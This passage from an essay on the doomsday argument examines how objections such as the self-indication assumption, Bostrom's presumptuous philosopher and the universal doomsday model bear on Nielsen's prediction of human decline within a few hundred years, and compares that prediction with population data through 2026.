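This is understandable, because Leslie kept returning to the subject. He read a paper on time and the anthropic principle to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Leningrad in November 1990. By the middle of 1994, the reference list of *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* had 16 entries for Leslie, including one duplicate, and one for Nielsen. Leslie and Gott had also each given other people a method to use or attack. Nielsen had published a striking conclusion in a paper with a title about fermion generations, where hardly anyone interested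 in human extinction would have looked.

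## The objections, applied to Nielsen's prediction

The physicists who did find Nielsen's lectures mostly cited them while rejecting or softening the doomsday argument. They were answering the argument in general, so it takes further work to see which of their objections apply to his prediction of a "few hundred years".

### Why a longer history may cancel the shift

In *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, Kopf, Krtouš and Page distinguish P₀(N), the probability that a human history with N people happens, from P(N), the probability that such a history happens and includes you. The doomsday argument starts from P(N). They think P₀(N) is more basic because a theory of human history, if we had one, would give us that probability.

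To get from one to the other, they assume that if two histories are equally probable, you are equally likely to be any of the people in either. A history with twice as many people then has twice the chance of including you:

$$P(N) = \frac{N\,P_0(N)}{E_0},$$

where E₀ is the average number of people in a history. The doomsday argument then divides by N, so the two factors cancel:

$$P(N \mid n) \propto \frac{1}{N}\cdot N\,P_0(N) = P_0(N) \text{ for } N \ge n.$$

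Birth rank still rules out totals smaller than itself, but it does nothing else. The extra factor of N is the self-indication assumption in mathematical form. In Bostrom's example, with a 5% prior for the smaller total, it works like this:

| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 5% | 95% |
| After allowing for one's own existence | about 0.005% | about 99.995% |
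| After learning one's birth rank | 5% | 95% |

Kopf, Krtouš and Page compare this to two roads, one with few houses and one with many. If you pick a house at random from all of them, it is probably on the road with many. If you then find that it is, say, the seventh from the north end, the roads become equally likely again, since each has exactly one seventh house.

They claim that anyone who starts from P₀(N) has no use for the doomsday argument, not that they have proved it wrong. Their case is weakest in the middle row of the table, where a person who knows nothing about their birth rank is almost certain of a vast human future merely because they exist.

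### When the argument makes a difference

Their second result holds even for someone who starts from P(N) and accepts the doomsday argument. Suppose P(N) is proportional to 1/N^s up to some enormous maximum. One can then calculate the expected total number of humans either by dropping only the totals that our birth rank rules out, or by also dividing P(N) by N, as the doomsday argument requires.

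| Exponent s | Only dropping impossible totals | With the doomsday argument |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | similar to births so far | similar to births so far |
| Between 1 and 2 | far larger | similar to births so far |
| Between 0 and 1 | far larger | far larger |

So the conclusion that doom is near depends on the doomsday argument only when s lies between 1 and 2. A steeper prior implies it without the argument, and with a flatter prior even the argument doesn't bring the expected total number of births close to the number so far.

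The vague prior used above to reconstruct Nielsen's prediction has s = 1, the borderline case. If the maximum is a million times the births so far, the expected total is about 14 times the births so far with the doomsday argument and about 72,000 times without it. Nielsen's prediction would therefore depend heavily on the argument. If 1/N is the prior for histories in general, P₀(N), and the maximum is the same, cancelling the argument raises the chance that the total will exceed twenty times the births so far from the reconstruction's 5% to about 78%.

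Nielsen could get his original figures back with a P₀(N) proportional to 1/N². Priors like this fit some things, such as the runs of Broadway shows. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum found that among shows that opened between 1970 and 1990, the number with a running time of T fell roughly as 1/T^1.7 beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days. He thinks this explains some of Gott's success in predicting how long shows would run. But he expects humanity's prospects to have two peaks, which no single power law has, because either we destroy ourselves or lose our technology fairly soon, or we colonise the galaxy and last a very long time. On this view, the number of people who lived before we could destroy ourselves is also nearly irrelevant to whether we will.

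### Souls waiting for bodies

The cancellation goes back to Dennis Dieks, who published a version in 1992. Bostrom, in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, finds that version not very transparent and credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with first showing that the two effects cancel exactly. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the same objection independently in 1999, and Olum defended it at length in 2000. Bostrom, an opponent, named the assumption it relies on. Ćirković reports in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* that Dieks himself had strong reservations about this assumption and held instead that knowing when one lives changes the priors by just the right amount. Ćirković thinks this amounts to the same assumption.

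Leslie had published a reply by 1992, but Kopf, Krtouš and Page discovered it only after working out their objection. Unlike people who fail to get a ticket in an ordinary lottery, people who are never born don't exist, and Leslie says it is wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied", with better hopes the more bodies there were going to be. Kopf, Krtouš and Page answer only that whether to start from P(N) or P₀(N) is a separate question. That is true, but their result depends on the answer.

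Olum examines it with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom would be 99% sure of heads. Olum says the chance is still one half, because your existence already favoured tails by a hundred to one before you looked at the room number.

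Olum then replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. If she picks her subjects at random, everyone should agree with his answer. The 99% figure is right only if she had promised you a place however the coin landed, and she can't have promised that to all thousand people. Since nobody has a special guarantee of being born, Olum uses random selection as the model for our own case.

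This doesn't quite answer Leslie. The volunteers exist before the experimenter picks them, and Leslie denies that this is true of us. Olum's better argument shows what happens without the self-indication assumption. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and doing great damage without killing everyone. We resolve to colonise space if it explodes, and otherwise to stay at home. An explosion would then put us among the first tiny fraction of all humans, so the doomsday argument makes it improbable, even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us. Ćirković replies that these are subjective probabilities and that no paradox follows. But it is hard to accept a rule that makes a plan for space colonies evidence about a star's past.

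### The price of the self-indication assumption

Bostrom's objection concerns cases where people don't know their birth rank, so nothing cancels the boost the assumption gives to large populations. In his best-known example, physicists in the year 2100 have two equally good theories left. One implies a trillion trillion observers in the universe, and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, since the second is a trillion times more likely. If the choice were between a finite universe and an infinite one, the assumption would make the infinite one certain. Bostrom thinks nobody can settle such questions by reasoning alone, and he rejects the assumption.

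Olum accepts the philosopher's reasoning if the theories were equally credible before anyone counted observers, but perhaps they weren't. If a stranger offers you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today, you will probably refuse, and you will still refuse if he offers ten million. Your trust must therefore fall at least as fast as his promises grow. Olum suggests that a theory might likewise deserve less credence in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the philosopher's reason for favoring the larger universe.

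This answer could restore Nielsen's doomsday shift, because the factor 1/N returns if one also penalises hypotheses about humanity in proportion to the number of humans. Olum needs the penalty to apply to speculative cosmology but not to whether we will avoid a nuclear war. That seems a reasonable distinction, but he would have to defend it.

Mogensen does not rely entirely on this dispute to reject the argument. You already know that you occupy a place in space and time that exactly one observer occupies, whether humanity's total is small or large. Given that knowledge, he says, you learn nothing more about the total from your birth rank.

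Yet Mogensen thinks a related argument survives. If our era determines whether humanity destroys itself or spreads to other planets, and a very long future follows, then we are among the most important people who will ever live. That is improbable in advance, so we should give more weight to extinction "within the next few hundred years", the same period that Nielsen named. Mogensen avoids this conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the distant future. His argument can't support Nielsen's, because it needs a premise about our importance that doesn't appear in the 1989 abstract. But it shows that someone who rejects the reasoning from birth rank can still have a similar reason for pessimism.

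### If there are many civilisations

A large universe probably contains many civilisations, and this weakens the doomsday argument even for people who reject the self-indication assumption. Bostrom shows that if we knew what fraction of civilisations stay small, the chance that ours does would equal that fraction, but we don't know the fraction.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, therefore apply the reasoning to the fraction itself. Let f be the fraction of civilisations that become long-lived, each with R times as many people as a short-lived one. Anyone early enough in their civilisation's history to be unsure of its fate is in our position, and the share of all observers in that position is

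$$P(\text{early} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + f(R-1)}.$$

This is much larger when f is small, so finding ourselves early is evidence that most civilisations die young, and that ours probably will too. But the effect is milder than in the original argument. If every value of f is equally likely beforehand, our chance of a long future falls from 50% to

$$\frac{1}{\ln R} - \frac{1}{R-1},$$

which is about 7% when R is a million. The original argument would have reduced the same 50% to about one in a million.

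The 7% assumes a single threat. With two independent threats, and the same ignorance about how many civilisations survive each, the argument lowers our chance of surviving both from 25% to about 1%. The chance can be far smaller when the number of threats is itself uncertain. In one model by Gerig and colleagues, half of all civilisations survive each threat. Raising the expected number of threats from about three to about six lowers our chance from 2% to two in a million, if long-lived civilisations are large enough. Gerig and colleagues summarise their results as "a few percent" when threats are few, but this figure depends on the prior as much as Nielsen's does. They also disagree with one another about the self-indication assumption, which would remove the effect entirely, and set it aside for the calculation.

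What counts as short-lived matters more for Nielsen's prediction. A civilisation that never leaves its planet and slowly dwindles for tens of thousands of years can count as short-lived, because it never becomes enormous. A 93% chance that our civilisation is short-lived in this sense is therefore no reason to expect it to end within a few centuries.

### Which objections reach Nielsen

The cancellation applies to any version of his prediction that treats his birth rank as a random draw, unless he meant his prior to be P(N) from the start. The abstract gives no prior, so we can't tell whether he did. The reference class problem affects him only if the cancellation fails, because, as Mogensen notes, the two shifts cancel for any reference class, provided one uses the same class for both. Without the cancellation, the choice of class matters a great deal. In Olum's example, God creates either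 ten humans, or ten humans and 990 chimpanzees. If you are one of the humans, the doomsday reasoning gives a 99% chance of the small group when chimpanzees count as observers and 50% when they don't. Nielsen would face the same problem with any descendants who differ greatly from us.

Nielsen's need for a separate forecast of births remains whether or not the cancellation succeeds.

A more popular objection, that a Cro-Magnon could have used the same argument and been wrong, does less damage to Nielsen's prediction. Bostrom replies that a method can mislead a few unlucky people and still serve most of them well. In fact, the Cro-Magnon's prediction might not have failed yet. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts births up to 8000 BCE at about 9 billion. With the vague prior, someone alive then would have been 95% confident that the total would stay below 180 billion, and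 PRB's figure for births up to 2022 is 117 billion. That person's even-odds limit of 18 billion was passed thousands of years ago. A prediction about births at the 95% level is very hard to prove wrong, whereas people can check a prediction of "a few hundred years".

### The population since 1989

World population has risen from about 5.2 billion in 1989 to 8.30 billion in July 2026, according to *Population When You Were Born*, which uses UN figures. Humanity has neither died out nor shrunk, but it is far too early for this to count against Nielsen's prediction. Roughly 5 billion people have been born since 1989. If 60 billion had been born by then, humanity had a 92% chance, under the vague prior, of reaching today's total.

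Birth figures since 1989 count against one reading of Nielsen's prediction, though. The reconstruction that put the 95% limit about 290 years away assumed that births would grow by 1.7% a year from 1989, which would have brought them to nearly 260 million in 2025. PRB's figures work out at about 136 million a year for 2000 to 2010 and 141 million for 2010 to 2022, and *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, regularly updated) gives 132 million for 2025.

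His other option, a fall in population, looks much more likely than it used to. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still its latest full projection, gives an 80% probability that the population will peak this century, compared with about 30% a decade earlier. However, the UN expects the population to fall only from around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s to about 10.2 billion in 2100, and a fall of 1% is hardly appreciable.

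In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick published a model in which the world population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). They think world fertility may fall below the replacement level in 2026.

Few population projections go far enough to cover Nielsen's "few hundred years". Samir KC, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), made one that does, and IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes his results. In the central scenario, the population falls by 58% between 2100 and 2300, to about 4.2 billion. This would fit Nielsen's words very well, since 2300 is 311 years after his lectures appeared and 4.2 billion is about a fifth below the population at the time. But the four scenarios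 range from about 1 billion people in 2300 to more than 15 billion, mainly because they assume different fertility rates.

If the central scenario comes true, Nielsen's prediction will have been right, but that won't show that his reasoning was. An outcome supports a theory only if the theory made it more likely than the alternatives did. Demographers expect a decline because women are having fewer children. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an average of 2.25 children per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. This forecast doesn't depend on anyone's birth rank, so someone who thinks the doomsday argument is worthless should expect the same decline.

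The argument didn't require a decline by 2300 either, because with a constant number of births per year, the total would stay below the argument's even-odds limit until then. Similarly, a population of 15 billion in 2300 would make Nielsen's sentence false but do little to weaken the argument. If total births passed 1.2 trillion, the argument's 95% limit, that would be much stronger evidence against the version with the vague prior.
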